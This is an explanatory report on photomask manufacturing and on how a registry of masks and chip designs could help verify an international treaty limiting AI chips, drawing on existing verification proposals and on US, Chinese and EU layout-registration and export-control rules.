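# Registering photomasks and chip designs to verify an AI chip treaty

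## How a chip design becomes a set of masks

A photomask, or mask, is a flat plate that carries the pattern for all or part of one layer of a computer chip. A lithography machine projects that pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive resist, and further processing turns the printed image into transistors or wiring. A chip has many layers, so a chip factory (a fab) needs a set of masks for each design it makes.

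A mask registry would be a list of masks and chip designs that an international inspectorate kept for the fabs states had declared under a treaty limiting AI chips. Inspectors could use it to trace a chip to a declared design, and an unlisted mask would be a sign of hidden production. No treaty has set up such a registry. Whether one could work depends a good deal on how masks are made and what links a mask to one design and one fab.

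### From circuit description to layout file

Engineers describe an AI chip's circuit in a specialised programming language, and synthesis software translates the description into a netlist, which lists the circuit's components and the connections between them. Place-and-route software then gives every component a position and draws the wires, producing a layout file, usually in the GDSII format or the newer OASIS format. *Fab Forensics*, a proposal by Bloom, Narahari and Simha for logging what fab workers do to customers' designs, describes this file as essentially a large database of polygons. Some of the polygons may come from other companies, because design houses buy ready-made blocks, and some of these blocks arrive as finished geometry that the vendor guarantees only for one fab's process.

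Tape-out is the release of the finished design. *Mebes Data Verification* (Garg, Saxena and Kumar, 2012) defines it as the point where the design team hands its database to the team that prepares the masks, which may be in the same company or at an outside fab. This is a natural moment for a registry to fix the contents of the file, for instance with a commitment, a short cryptographic value that identifies the file's exact contents without revealing them.

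### From layout file to finished mask

In mask data preparation, the mask team modifies the drawn polygons before they go onto the masks. The team first combines drawn layers by logical operations. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the pattern for one mask is made by adding nine drawn layers and subtracting another. The team also widens or narrows shapes to suit the process, magnifies the pattern by a factor of four and converts it into a format mask-writing machines can read.

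Optical proximity correction changes the design most drastically. Light spreads at the edges of very small features, so a plain rectangle on the mask would print on the wafer with rounded corners and shortened ends. Software distorts the mask shapes in advance to compensate, and adds small helper shapes that don't print. The most thorough variant, inverse lithography, calculates the mask backwards from the desired wafer image. *Mask technology*, a chapter of an online textbook on chipmaking, describes the resulting curved contours as bearing no resemblance to a drawn template. An inspector could not match such a mask to its layout file by eye, and would need software and a record of every change made between the two.

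These corrections need a great deal of computing. Nvidia says a typical mask set takes 30 million or more hours of processor time, enough to keep large data centres busy at the foundries (fabs that make chips to other companies' designs). Nvidia sells the hardware meant to replace those processors, so it has a reason to stress this burden. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Tackles Chipmaking Process, Claims 40X Speed Up with cuLitho* reported in 2023 Nvidia's claim that its hardware cut the time for one mask from several weeks to eight hours. If that holds up in practice, a secret mask set needs much less computing than it once did, and inspectors should not count on noticing the computation.

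Chipmakers already check the prepared data before anyone writes a mask, because one wrong mask can ruin a chip project. The mask team asks the designers to repeat its operations on their own copy of the file and compare the results, and it builds the set only once the results match. Garg and colleagues want designers to catch, among other faults, a mask team working from the wrong release of the layout file, which can happen when a design has gone out several times. The industry therefore has its own reasons to check that a mask comes from the right file, but it does so on the customer's behalf and assumes that both parties want the truth.

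The mask shop then writes the pattern onto a mask blank, a coated plate without a pattern. An electron beam draws the pattern in a layer of resist on the blank, and the shop develops the resist, etches the coating beneath it and strips off the remaining resist. A single beam would take far too long to write an advanced mask, so the newest machines steer several hundred thousand beams at once. Even so, mask makers in an industry survey reported an average write time of 12.14 hours per mask on these multi-beam machines (TMCnet, 2020).

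The shop then inspects the mask for defects, checks it against the customer's data, and repairs what it can. It cleans the mask, usually mounts a pellicle (a thin membrane that keeps dust away from the pattern), inspects the mask again and ships it. Photronics, a large independent mask maker, describes this sequence in its annual report for fiscal 2025 (*Form 10-K*).

How long this takes depends on the process. *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for an AI chip architecture, allows two to three months from the first data preparation to production-ready masks at the leading edge. Photronics typically ships within one day to three weeks of an order, and customers sometimes want the first several layers within 24 hours of sending their data. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Photronics counts only from the order and most chip designs in volume production use older, simpler processes.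 The short deadlines still matter for a registry, because a mask set can reach the fab in pieces and a registration procedure that took a week per mask would delay production that the treaty permits.

### Exposure in the scanner

In the fab, a lithography machine called a scanner shines light onto the mask and projects an image onto the wafer at a quarter of the mask's scale. A line 20 nanometres wide on the wafer is therefore 80 nanometres wide on the mask, and small errors in the mask shrink along with the pattern. One exposure covers an area called the exposure field, which is at most 26 by 33 mm on standard scanners. At mask scale that is 104 by 132 mm, which fits on the industry's 6-inch square plates. A large AI processor can take up most of a field, while many copies of a small chip fit within one. The scanner prints one field at a time, moving the wafer between exposures, until the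 wafer is full. After etching and other steps, the wafer comes back for the next layer, which uses a different mask.

Every patterned layer therefore needs at least one mask. Some need several, because a scanner cannot print lines packed more tightly than its light and lenses allow. The fab gets round this with multiple patterning: it splits a dense layer into two or more sparser patterns and prints them one after another, each from its own mask. Another method deposits material along the sides of printed lines to multiply them, then uses extra "cut" masks to remove the pieces that the circuit does not need. James, writing on TSMC's 5-nanometre process, gives the case of a metal layer whose lines repeat every 30 nanometres. With older light sources it would need either three rounds of printing and etching or the line-multiplying method done twice over, and a couple of cut masks on top. A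 single exposure with extreme ultraviolet light replaces all of that. (TSMC is the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. "5-nanometre" and similar names are labels for process generations, not measurements.)

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the previous generation's deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the two need different kinds of mask. A DUV mask is a glass plate that lets light through except where a coating, chrome in the simplest type, blocks or weakens it. Every material absorbs EUV light, so an EUV mask has to be a mirror, made of about forty pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers that reflect roughly 70 percent of the light that hits them. An absorber on top, usually a tantalum compound, forms the pattern.

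EUV masks are also inspected differently. To see an EUV pattern as the scanner will project it, an inspector needs a tool that uses EUV light. Fujimura and Willis (2024), in *12th eBeam initiative survey reports semiconductor industry*, put the share of EUV masks inspected that way at 30 percent in 2023. The people they surveyed in the industry expected it to reach 63 percent by 2026.

Fabs use EUV only for the finest layers and still print most of the others with DUV, which is faster and cheaper per exposure, so an advanced mask set contains both kinds of plate. A registry that covered only EUV masks would miss most of the set. It would also miss every chip from a fab that has no EUV scanners, and such fabs can reach quite advanced processes. The Chinese foundry SMIC makes 7-nanometre processors with DUV alone, as Tom's Hardware's *New chip crunch looming?* describes, though this takes more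 exposures and more masks.

### How many masks, and what they cost

At an engineering conference in December 2019, TSMC presented a graph of how the number of masks changed from one process to the next, but without absolute figures. Outsiders have estimated the counts by assuming about 60 masks for the 16-nanometre process and scaling from there. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* and AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* reached similar estimates.

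| TSMC process | WikiChip Fuse | AnandTech |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | about 60 | about 60 |
| 10 nm | 78 | 80–85 |
| 7 nm, without EUV | 87 | 90–95 |
| 5 nm, with EUV | 81 | 75–80 |
| 5 nm, if made without EUV | 115 | over 110 |

Scotten Jones, who models manufacturing costs, estimated about 70 masks for the 5-nanometre process, according to Cadence, a maker of chip design software. The only figure from a designer for an actual AI chip is Nvidia's. It said in 2023 that its H100 processor, which TSMC makes on a variant of the 5-nanometre process, takes 89 masks. A fair range for an AI chip of that generation is 70 to 90 masks with EUV and more than 100 without it. Because the range is this wide, outsiders cannot tell from public sources exactly how many masks a complete set should have, so the fab would have to declare the number to inspectors for each process and product.

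Newer processes may increase the number of masks again. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, TSMC's 5-nanometre process already had one layer that needed more than one EUV exposure, and its 3-nanometre process has several. A new type of EUV scanner, called High-NA, prints finer lines but covers only half the usual field, so a layer of a full-size chip needs two masks and the fab has to stitch the halves together. TSMC (2026) plans to use these scanners in volume production from 2030. In September 2026, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that builds the scanners, started an initiative for 12-inch masks, which would make stitching unnecessary. They aim to have production systems ready by 2033.

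The best recent figure for the cost of a mask set comes from a 2025 panel discussion, Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?* The lithographer Harry Levinson, relaying a colleague's point, mentioned a $10 million to $20 million mask set for a highly complex logic chip. The figure is rough, but it is consistent with rising costs, since another panelist recalled that sets for the 45-nanometre generation cost over a million dollars when they were new. Fabs also have to replace masks as they wear out, which happens sooner with EUV masks than with DUV masks.

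### Why masks attract verifiers

Every wafer of a given chip has to pass under every mask in that chip's set. Electron beams can draw the pattern straight onto the wafer without masks, but this is still too slow for mass production. One mask can expose many thousands of wafers, and a standard 300 mm wafer fits about sixty chips of full-field size. A set that prints ten thousand wafers therefore produces some 600,000 large processors, including faulty ones that the fab discards. An inspector can track eighty or ninety plates far more easily than hundreds of thousands of chips spread across data centres around the world.

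A single chip design needs few masks, but the industry makes many. In a 2019 survey listed in Semiconductor Engineering's *2022 Survey*, eleven mask makers reported 599,536 masks in a year, of which 2,789 were EUV masks. EUV production has grown since then, but most of the world's masks have nothing to do with AI processors, and a registry would need a rule to exclude them. Covering only the most advanced processes could miss early versions of AI chips. Aki Fujimura, head of the mask software company D2S, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change* that a start-up with a new AI chip will prove it on a cheaper process before paying for EUV masks.

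The cost of masks would not deter a state that badly wanted AI chips, because a $20 million mask set spread over 600,000 processors comes to about $33 each. Mask costs matter more for small runs. In a 2026 panel, Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, Levinson mentioned a supplier of military chips for whom they were a problem, and said that a fleet of 19 B-2 bombers might need only 19 chips plus spares. For a treaty about large numbers of AI chips, the expense is useful mainly because it pays for specialised blanks, writing machines and inspection tools, which are hard to obtain and whose use leaves records at more than one company.

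Each mask set is also specific to one design (or a known group of designs that share the plates) and to one process. Bloom and colleagues assume that a thief could do little with a stolen set at a fab with different technology, because the corrections and dimensions on the plates are specific to the original process. They did not test this, but it follows from the way mask data preparation works. The protection is weaker where a company runs the same process at two sites, because a set made for the declared fab might work at an undeclared one.

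A registry is meant to catch cheating inside a fab that a state has openly declared. Suppose the fab makes phone processors and inspectors visit from time to time. Between two declared runs, the operators could load a different mask set and print AI chips for a few days with the same scanners and staff. The building would look the same from outside, and the managers could write off the missing phone wafers as scrap. A thousand diverted wafers would yield up to 60,000 large AI processors. The operators would have to change the masks, however, so a mask in the fab that matches no registered design would be strong evidence of cheating. If the fab is allowed to make some AI chips, it could also use a registered mask set to run more wafers than it reports. Bloom and colleagues call this overbuilding, and inspectors could not detect it from a list of masks unless they also knew how many wafers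 each mask had exposed.

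## What has been proposed for treaty verification

Several proposals for verifying AI treaties would send inspectors into chip fabs. States would mainly declare chips, data centres, fabs and chipmaking machines, and under some proposals experts would also examine chip designs. How much a mask registry would add depends on what the treaty is for.

A treaty could limit how many AI chips a state makes or owns, ban certain designs outright, or allow AI chips only if they contain particular security features, such as a circuit that stops the chip when its licence runs out. To check a limit on numbers, inspectors need to know how many wafers each AI mask set has printed, but they need only a fairly rough idea of the circuit. To enforce a ban, they need to know enough about every design in the fab to recognise a forbidden one. They need the most detail to prove that a security feature is present,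 because a single altered layer might disable it.

### Counting AI chips

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how inspectors might account for AI chips under a hypothetical treaty. States would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, along with the machines that make such chips. Baker uses this system to show that methods from nuclear arms control could be adapted to AI chips, but does not recommend it.

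A state could make chips secretly by under-reporting what its declared machines produce, by putting undeclared machines in a declared fab, or by building a secret fab. Baker suggests detecting under-reporting with instruments on the machines or their power supply, checks on the fab's purchases of materials, and permanent monitoring of what leaves the site. To find undeclared machines, he adds inspections of the building, including what nuclear inspectors call design information verification, which checks the layout of the facility (not chip designs) and is meant to reveal secret rooms. He relies on satellites, suppliers' sales records and inspections at suspicious sites to find secret fabs.

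These measures would work well against a fab that processed more wafers than it reported. They would be less effective against a fab that swapped masks between declared runs, because its wafer count and purchases of materials would look roughly normal. Inspectors at the gate would have to open packages and recognise the chips inside to detect the swap. Baker's appendix on chip accounts does not mention masks, but the instruments he proposes would be much more useful if they also recorded which mask was in the scanner.

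A simpler method is to estimate what a fab can make from its equipment and size. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors could use the presence of EUV scanners to tell what kinds of chip a site can make, and its floor area or number of lithography machines to put an upper limit on output. These are hard to fake with paperwork, but they only measure capacity. If a fab could make a million AI processors a year and reports 100,000, it may have used the rest of its capacity for phone chips, or the report may be false. A lack of EUV scanners doesn't rule out AI chip production either, since SMIC makes advanced processors without them.

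Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a registry in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Their table of things to register lists AI chips, data centres, fabs and some chipmaking equipment, and pairs each with random on-site inspections. At a fab, inspectors would check that the production lines were not making unregistered AI chips and that each registered machine was still on its registered line. The table omits masks and chip designs, so it doesn't specify how an inspector would recognise an unregistered chip on a half-finished wafer. The masks in use would be better evidence than the size of the chips, though size would help.

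Masks could also greatly reduce inspection work. Baker estimates how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a serious violation. If a fraction *f* of all chips is illicit, a random sample of *n* chips misses all of them with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, so inspectors need a sample of about 2.3/*f*. Baker assumes a world stock of 2.5 billion relevant chips, a deliberately very high figure, and a violation that needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Inspectors would then have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year. By comparison, he estimates that nuclear inspectors physically inventory about 140,000 items a year.

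A single mask set could print 100,000 large processors on about 1,700 wafers, or somewhat more wafers to allow for faulty chips. Checking masks could therefore reduce the number of chips that inspectors need to check, but only for new chips from declared fabs. A mask registry could not find chips that were made before the treaty or later moved out of a declared data centre, so inspectors would still need to sample chips.

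### Banning some designs

A ban might cover every AI chip above some level of performance, or every chip that is not on an approved list. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider chips that can run finished AI models but are too inefficient to train new ones. If a treaty permitted these and banned the rest, inspectors would have to tell the two kinds apart. Scher and Thiergart think developing and testing such chips would take at least two years, and that making them useless for training might be impossible. They point to an article showing how to train models on Inferentia, an Amazon chip built for running them. A registry therefore could not rely on a chip's name or advertised purpose, and someone would have to study its circuit.

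Scher and Thiergart also propose that inspectors look for unauthorised production, using cameras, interviews with staff and audits of stock. They think this could start within a year if governments were as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001, though they have little confidence in their feasibility estimates in general. They estimate that fewer than twenty fabs make cutting-edge AI chips, which is a manageable number to inspect. Inspectors would have to cover more sites if the ban included chips made on older processes.

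The idea closest to mask control comes from Aarne and Petrie's report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, and it applies to a secure "guarantee processor" rather than to the AI chip itself. This processor sits beside the AI chip and can prove to outsiders what the chip has been doing, or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Rival states would all have to trust the processor, so they would want its fab to make the agreed design and nothing else. Aarne and Petrie suggest that manufacturing equipment could perhaps be locked to that design, so that each machine would need authorisation from a representative of the international body before it could produce a different one.

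In lithography, such a lock would have to work through the masks. A scanner prints whatever pattern is on the mask, so it can only be "locked to a design" if it can identify the mask and check it against a list of approved ones. Locking the machines that etch wafers or deposit material would achieve less, because many designs made on the same process go through similar steps. In practice the proposal would need a small mask registry, covering one product at one fab.

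Extending the lock to a large foundry would be difficult. A fab that makes only guarantee processors rarely needs to switch products, so an official could approve each change in person. A foundry with many customers changes masks constantly, so it would need an automatic check against the registry, with human approval only when a new mask set arrived. The lock would also sit in a building controlled by the host state, which under a treaty is the party most likely to tamper with it. Even so, an unbroken lock would stop a forbidden run before the first wafer, which inspections do not. That matters more for a ban than for a limit on numbers, where a few extra wafers may be tolerable.

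### Proving that security features were built in

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes the sort of feature a treaty might require. The design places many copies of a security block in the AI chip. Each block uses cryptography to check that a licence is genuine, and a fresh random number in each exchange prevents a user from reusing an old licence. The blocks use standard circuit components, so fabs could make them with existing processes.

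Such blocks appear in the AI chip's layout file and on its masks. A mask set that left them out would break the treaty even if the fab reported every chip it printed. A separate guarantee processor does not appear on the AI chip's masks, so inspectors would have to check the fab that makes the processor and the site where the two are joined. Which masks the inspectorate needs to check therefore depends on the choice of feature.

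Scher and Thiergart propose that international inspectors evaluate chip designs and then confirm that a few randomly chosen chips match them. They expect such tests may be needed at many points in a chip's development. A small group of experts from each country could do the work under tight security to prevent designs from leaking. To compare chips with designs, the inspectors would need access to a fixed version of each design they had reviewed, so the proposal already requires most of a design registry.

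Inspectors could also look earlier in production. Wasil and colleagues suggest taking sample chips midway, when some of the lower layers should be easier to see. Baker considers inspecting the chipmaking machines to verify that they will build in the required features, but expects this to be harder, more disruptive and riskier for secrets than inspecting chips. Inspecting a lithography scanner would also not show whether the chips will have an off-switch, because that difference is on the masks and the scanner is the same either way.

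A mask that matches its approved design will still reproduce any hidden weakness in that design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that states who distrust the designer have to verify both that the chip matches its claimed design and that the design has no backdoors. A mask registry helps only with the first. Aarne and Petrie take the risk of a compromised design seriously for guarantee processors, and mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. They propose an international review in which the designers justify each choice, a new design that rival states develop together, or two processors from rival blocs whose outputs must agree.

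To check that finished chips match their designs, inspectors can strip them layer by layer and scan each layer. This is slow and destroys the chip, so inspectors can test only a sample. Aarne and Petrie propose extensive tests on about one in a thousand finished devices. If a batch contains *n* compromised devices, the chance that at least one lands in the sample is 1 − 0.999^*n*. This is 63 percent for 1,000 compromised devices, which is their example, but less than 10 percent for 100 and more than 99 percent for 5,000. The chance of finding the flaw is lower, because they would put only some of the sampled chips through the most thorough imaging.

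An altered mask puts the same flaw into every chip it prints, so sampling should catch it if the fab uses it for long. Sampling could miss a short run, which a record of the masks would help to detect. More fundamentally, inspectors can't sample chips that the fab printed from other masks and never declared. A registry of masks is therefore more valuable for verifying chip counts and bans than for verifying required features, which inspectors can largely check on finished chips.

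The most recent of these proposals, *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), reviews ways to protect a chip's integrity from design through manufacturing and finds that no single technique is enough. It recommends several layers of defence, with the strictest checks on the chips where an attack would do most harm. Neutral verification bodies and methods of sharing data without exposing trade secrets would help overcome the industry's secrecy.

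Grading the checks in this way would suit a mask registry, because few of the world's masks are used to make AI processors. But a cheating state would try to hide its AI chips among the products that are checked least, for instance by labelling a mask set as one for a phone processor. Even the lightest check would therefore have to show that a mask set does not print an AI chip.

### The four claims behind a registry entry

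When inspectors trace a chip back to a registered design, they rely on four separate claims. Somebody has to check each one.

The first link is between the declared chip and the layout file, which must describe that chip. A state could register the layout file for an AI processor and declare it as a network chip. The masks would match the registry, and only an expert who examined the circuit would notice the false declaration.

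Next, the file has to match the masks after the changes made in data preparation. The industry's own checks are only a partial model, because under a treaty the designer and the mask team might cheat together.

The link from mask to wafer covers which masks the fab used and how often it used them. A complete set of masks that match the design file proves little if the fab can add another mask or swap one for a few hours. *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing* (Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues, 2021) is a patent on a method that builds three-dimensional images of the chip from the design file and compares them with images built from measurements taken in the fab during production. The method is meant to catch malicious changes to a chip, but a treaty inspector could use the same comparison. Because it checks the wafer directly against the file, it tests the links from file to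 mask and from mask to wafer together. However, a patent is not evidence that the method works at production scale, and the measurements would come from the fab under suspicion. The method would also miss any wafer that nobody measured.

The last link is from wafer to product. Finished wafers are cut into chips, which are tested and then either discarded or packaged. Baker's unique identifiers are useful once a chip has one, but counting them misses any chip that disappeared before it was numbered. Inspectors can use exposure records to check for missing chips, because the products and the scrap together should add up to the number of chips the masks printed.

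A limit on the number of AI chips depends mostly on the links from mask to wafer and from wafer to product, as long as inspectors know which designs are AI chips. A ban on certain designs depends on every link up to the wafer, since printing a forbidden chip is already a breach. A rule requiring certain features can involve all four links, because manufacturers join a separate guarantee processor to the AI chip only after cutting both from their wafers.

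## Laws that already record chip layouts or control masks

Companies already give governments some of the information that a treaty registry would need. In the United States and China, chip designers file their layouts to protect them from copying. US export rules require fabs to find out who designed an advanced chip, and roughly how powerful it is, before delivering it. The European Union (EU) requires a licence to export masks for certain AI chips. None of these governments set out to count chips or find hidden production, so each set of rules leaves out things that treaty inspectors would want.

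| Regime | Compulsory? | What goes on record | Does anyone have to compare it with a physical mask? | Does it cover chips made and used at home? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mask-work registration | No, but owners who don't register lose the right | Pictures of the layers, sample chips | No | Yes, if the owner registers |
| Chinese layout-design registration | No, but the right begins only with registration | Layout drawings, a declaration of originality, sometimes a sample chip | No | Yes, if the owner registers |
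| US foundry rules | Yes, for advanced chips under US export law | The designer's identity, claims about the chip | No | Not in the United States |
| EU control of masks | Yes, when a listed mask leaves the EU | Export licences | No | No |

### Chip layouts filed as intellectual property

The US Congress passed the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act in 1984, when a company could still copy a rival's chip by photographing it layer by layer and making masks from the pictures. The Act gives the owner of a "mask work" ten years of exclusive rights in it. A mask work is the series of images that make up the chip's layers, in whatever form the owner stores them, rather than the physical masks. Owners lose their rights if they don't apply to register the mask work with the US Copyright Office within two years of first selling the chip.

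To register a chip that is already on sale, the owner deposits four samples and a picture of every layer, enlarged at least twenty times. The owner can withhold at most two layers in five as trade secrets, and must replace them with a printout of the design data or with pictures that have the sensitive parts blacked out. The Office allows more secrecy for chips that have not yet gone on sale. The remaining layers are usually enough to recognise a copy, so these rules work well enough for copying disputes. They would not work for a treaty that required an off-switch, because a change that disables the switch could be on a withheld layer.

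Pictures are also of little use for advanced chips. If a metal layer has lines that repeat every 30 nanometres, enlarging it twenty times leaves the lines 0.6 micrometres apart, about a hundredth of the width of a hair. Getting them a readable 0.3 mm apart would require enlarging the layer 10,000 times, and the picture of a full-field chip would then measure 260 by 330 metres. A treaty registry would have to take the layout file itself, or a commitment to it.

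Few companies register their mask works. The U.S. Copyright Office's *USCO Annual Report Facts at a Glance* lists 415,780 registrations in fiscal 2025, all but 148 of them for literary works, performing arts and visual arts. Unless the Office counts mask works under one of those three headings, it registered at most 148 that year. The 2019 industry survey counted enough masks for about 6,000 sets, even at a hundred masks per set. Designers probably see little value in mask-work protection because copying a modern chip takes an advanced fab as well as pictures of the chip. Inspectors could not treat the US register as even a rough list of the chips in production.

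China has a similar register and has just tightened its rules. The State Council's new *集成电路布图设计保护条例* (2026), or Regulations on the Protection of Layout Designs of Integrated Circuits, took effect on 15 October 2026. Applicants file a copy or drawings of the layout and a declaration of originality, and add a sample if the chip is already in commercial use. They too have two years from the first commercial use to file.

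The new declaration requires applicants to identify which areas of the layout are original, the main design points, and the functions those areas perform. Li (2026), in *China Strengthens Protection and Utilization of Layout-Designs of Integrated Circuits*, argues that this turns an abstract legal test into a document officials can examine, and that it prevents owners from broadening their claims later. Such a functional map would greatly help treaty inspectors, who would otherwise have to work out what each block does from the polygons. But it would have to cover the whole chip, and Chinese applicants describe only the original parts. A designer could assemble a powerful AI chip largely from purchased blocks that nobody would claim as original.

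The China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), which runs the register, carries out only a preliminary examination. It can reject an application if, for example, the design plainly falls outside the legal definitions, the drawings don't clearly show the original parts, or the applicant has fabricated the work. It does not have to judge originality at this stage, and the regulations do not require examiners to compare the drawings with a mask, or even with the sample chip. Lower-level rules cover some practical details, and CNIPA's *Public Consultation on Supporting Rules and Normative Documents* (2026) invited comments on drafts of those rules until 3 September.

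Faulty entries can still be discovered after registration, because anyone may now ask CNIPA to revoke one that breaks the rules. Under the 2001 regulations, outsiders could only suggest revocation, according to the National Law Review's *China's Revised Circuit Layout Design Regulations Cover Photonic and Quantum Integrated Circuits* (2026). A treaty could let member states challenge each other's entries in the same way. Competing companies have a commercial reason to look for faulty registrations, and rival states would have a stronger reason, but they would need to see enough of an entry to suspect a fault.

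China's access rules partly address companies' worries about theft. The public can consult the register and look at the layout on paper, but for an advanced chip the paper copy will reveal very little. Only state bodies that need the electronic version for official duties, such as a court case, can see or copy it, and officials who leak unpublished content face punishment. A treaty registry could go further by publishing only the existence of an entry and a commitment to its file, and letting inspectors open the file under controlled conditions if someone challenges the entry.

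A treaty should not copy China's exemption for sensitive designs. Under that exemption, applicants follow separate state rules if a layout involves national security or other major state interests and needs to stay secret. Such an exemption is normal for an intellectual-property office, but military AI chips are among the chips a rival state would most want a treaty registry to include.

Both countries also let companies file too late for a treaty registry. A company can sell a chip for almost two years before filing, and a fab could print hundreds of thousands of processors in that time. A treaty registry would need the entry before the mask shop wrote the first mask. Both registers also record the chip's layout but not the changes made in mask data preparation, so even a complete and accurate filing would not let an inspector confirm that a particular mask belonged to the design.

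### Export rules that make fabs vet designs

US export rules are compulsory, and they apply to fabs as well as designers. The main text is *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, issued it in January 2025, after chips that TSMC had made for the Chinese designer Sophgo reportedly turned up in Huawei's AI processors.

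The rule reverses the burden of proof. If a logic chip comes from roughly the 16-nanometre process or a newer one, the fab and the packaging company must presume that it is a controlled AI chip for data centres. They can overcome the presumption in three ways, which the law firm ArentFox Schiff and the legal news site JD Supra, in *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*, both describe:

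- A designer whom BIS treats as "approved" or "authorized" attests, for instance with a datasheet, that the chip's performance is below the control thresholds.
- The fab packages the chip itself, outside Macau and a group of countries that includes China, and attests that the finished package has fewer than a set number of transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved verifies the transistor count instead.

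The datasheet is the weakest evidence of these, because it comes from the party with the most reason to lie. A fab knows the size of the chip and the density of its own process, so it can estimate the transistor count without relying on its customer. The packaging company sees whether several modest chips are combined into one powerful package. None of these checks involves comparing a mask with a design file, although the fab has both.

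Approved designers are companies that have applied to BIS and passed a review by a government committee. Authorized designers have not been through that review but meet other criteria, including where they are headquartered. Fabs that export to authorized designers must make extra technical and customer checks and report to the government (WilmerHale, *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*, 2025).

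Authorized status was meant to be temporary for most companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first set 13 April 2026 as the deadline for applying to become an approved designer. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026, after which applicants may count as authorized for 180 days. BIS expected the extension to add 20 approved designers and 385 hours of paperwork, or about 19 hours per company. The paperwork is this light because BIS vets each company but not its individual designs. An approved designer could later send the fab a forbidden design with a false datasheet, and checking the list of approved designers would not reveal this.

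BIS tightened the system with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The National Law Review (2026) reports that fabs now need a licence to deliver an advanced AI chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized. Transistor counts also generally no longer suffice if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in China, certain other countries on US control lists, or one of five newly controlled countries (Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand). The designer itself must then be approved or authorized.

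The new rule also causes problems for some friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that only designers headquartered in Taiwan or two groups of favoured countries can become authorized. Israeli designers of advanced chips therefore face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

The presumption is the part of these rules most worth borrowing, because it would help against mislabelled mask sets. If the treaty presumed that every mask set for an advanced process printed AI chips, the designer would have to supply evidence that it did not. Most honest phone-chip makers could do this easily if the treaty accepted a simple physical measure such as transistor count. The presumption would still put some burden on every company that used an advanced process, including many with no connection to AI.

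A registry should also record who owns the designer and who ordered the chips. BIS considers the designer's location and its ultimate parent separately, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule just by opening a design office abroad. According to Holland & Knight, a related BIS control on hardware "for" Chinese companies includes cases where such a company buys the chips indirectly or is the main remote user of a data centre's computing power. A treaty that gave each state a quota would need similar rules, because otherwise a state could order chips through a front company and have them counted against another state's quota.

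The November rule also requires monthly reports to BIS when companies with US headquarters receive certain chips without a licence in the five newly controlled countries. Each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the product name, its performance, the quantity and the date. A treaty could use these reports as a model and add the identity of the mask set and the number of wafers printed, so that inspectors could compare deliveries with exposure records from the fab.

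Two features of the US export rules would not work in a treaty between rivals. The US decides whom to trust partly by nationality, and China would be very unlikely to accept a registry that used the same country lists. The rules also cover only exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so they don't apply when a US fab makes chips for a US data centre and has them packaged at home. The US claims control over many chips made abroad with American technology, but that gives it no practical way to inspect a Chinese fab that supplies Chinese customers.

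### The EU's licence requirement for masks

EU export law covers the masks themselves. The current control list, Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288, took effect on 20 November 2026. According to the National Law Review's summary (2026), the update extended the EU's controls to a band of less powerful chips designed for data centres. Masks and imprint templates (stamps that press a pattern into the resist) for these chips now need an export licence. Masks were already on the list, since Mondaq mentioned them among the controls in the 2025 update.

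A mask's legal status therefore depends on the chip it is for. A treaty registry should use the same rule, because neither the blank nor the plate size distinguishes an AI mask from another advanced mask. But the rule is hard to apply from the plate alone, since a single layer does not show how fast the finished chip will run or whether it is meant for a data centre or a car. The mask shop would normally have to ask its customer, and a customs officer could do little more than read the answer. A registry would record that answer permanently and link each mask to a declared chip, so inspectors could check the entry against the design.

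Licensing would produce an incomplete record even of the masks that leave the EU. National authorities issue the licences, so the records start out in separate national systems. Exporters also need no individual licence to send eligible goods to nine destinations, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, because a standing authorisation covers them. Taiwan and South Korea are not among the nine, so masks for their fabs would need a different authorisation. A treaty registry could not exempt friendly destinations in this way, because inspectors would need to follow every mask to the fab that received it.

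The larger gap is that export controls generally don't cover masks made and used in the same country. The opening recital of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), the previous version of the list, ties the controls to goods that leave the EU, pass through it or go to a country outside it. If a German mask shop makes a mask set for a German fab, none of these conditions applies, and the list generally requires no licence. An export licence also gives inspectors no record of what happens to a mask after delivery, including how many wafers it printed, when it wore out or whether anyone destroyed it.

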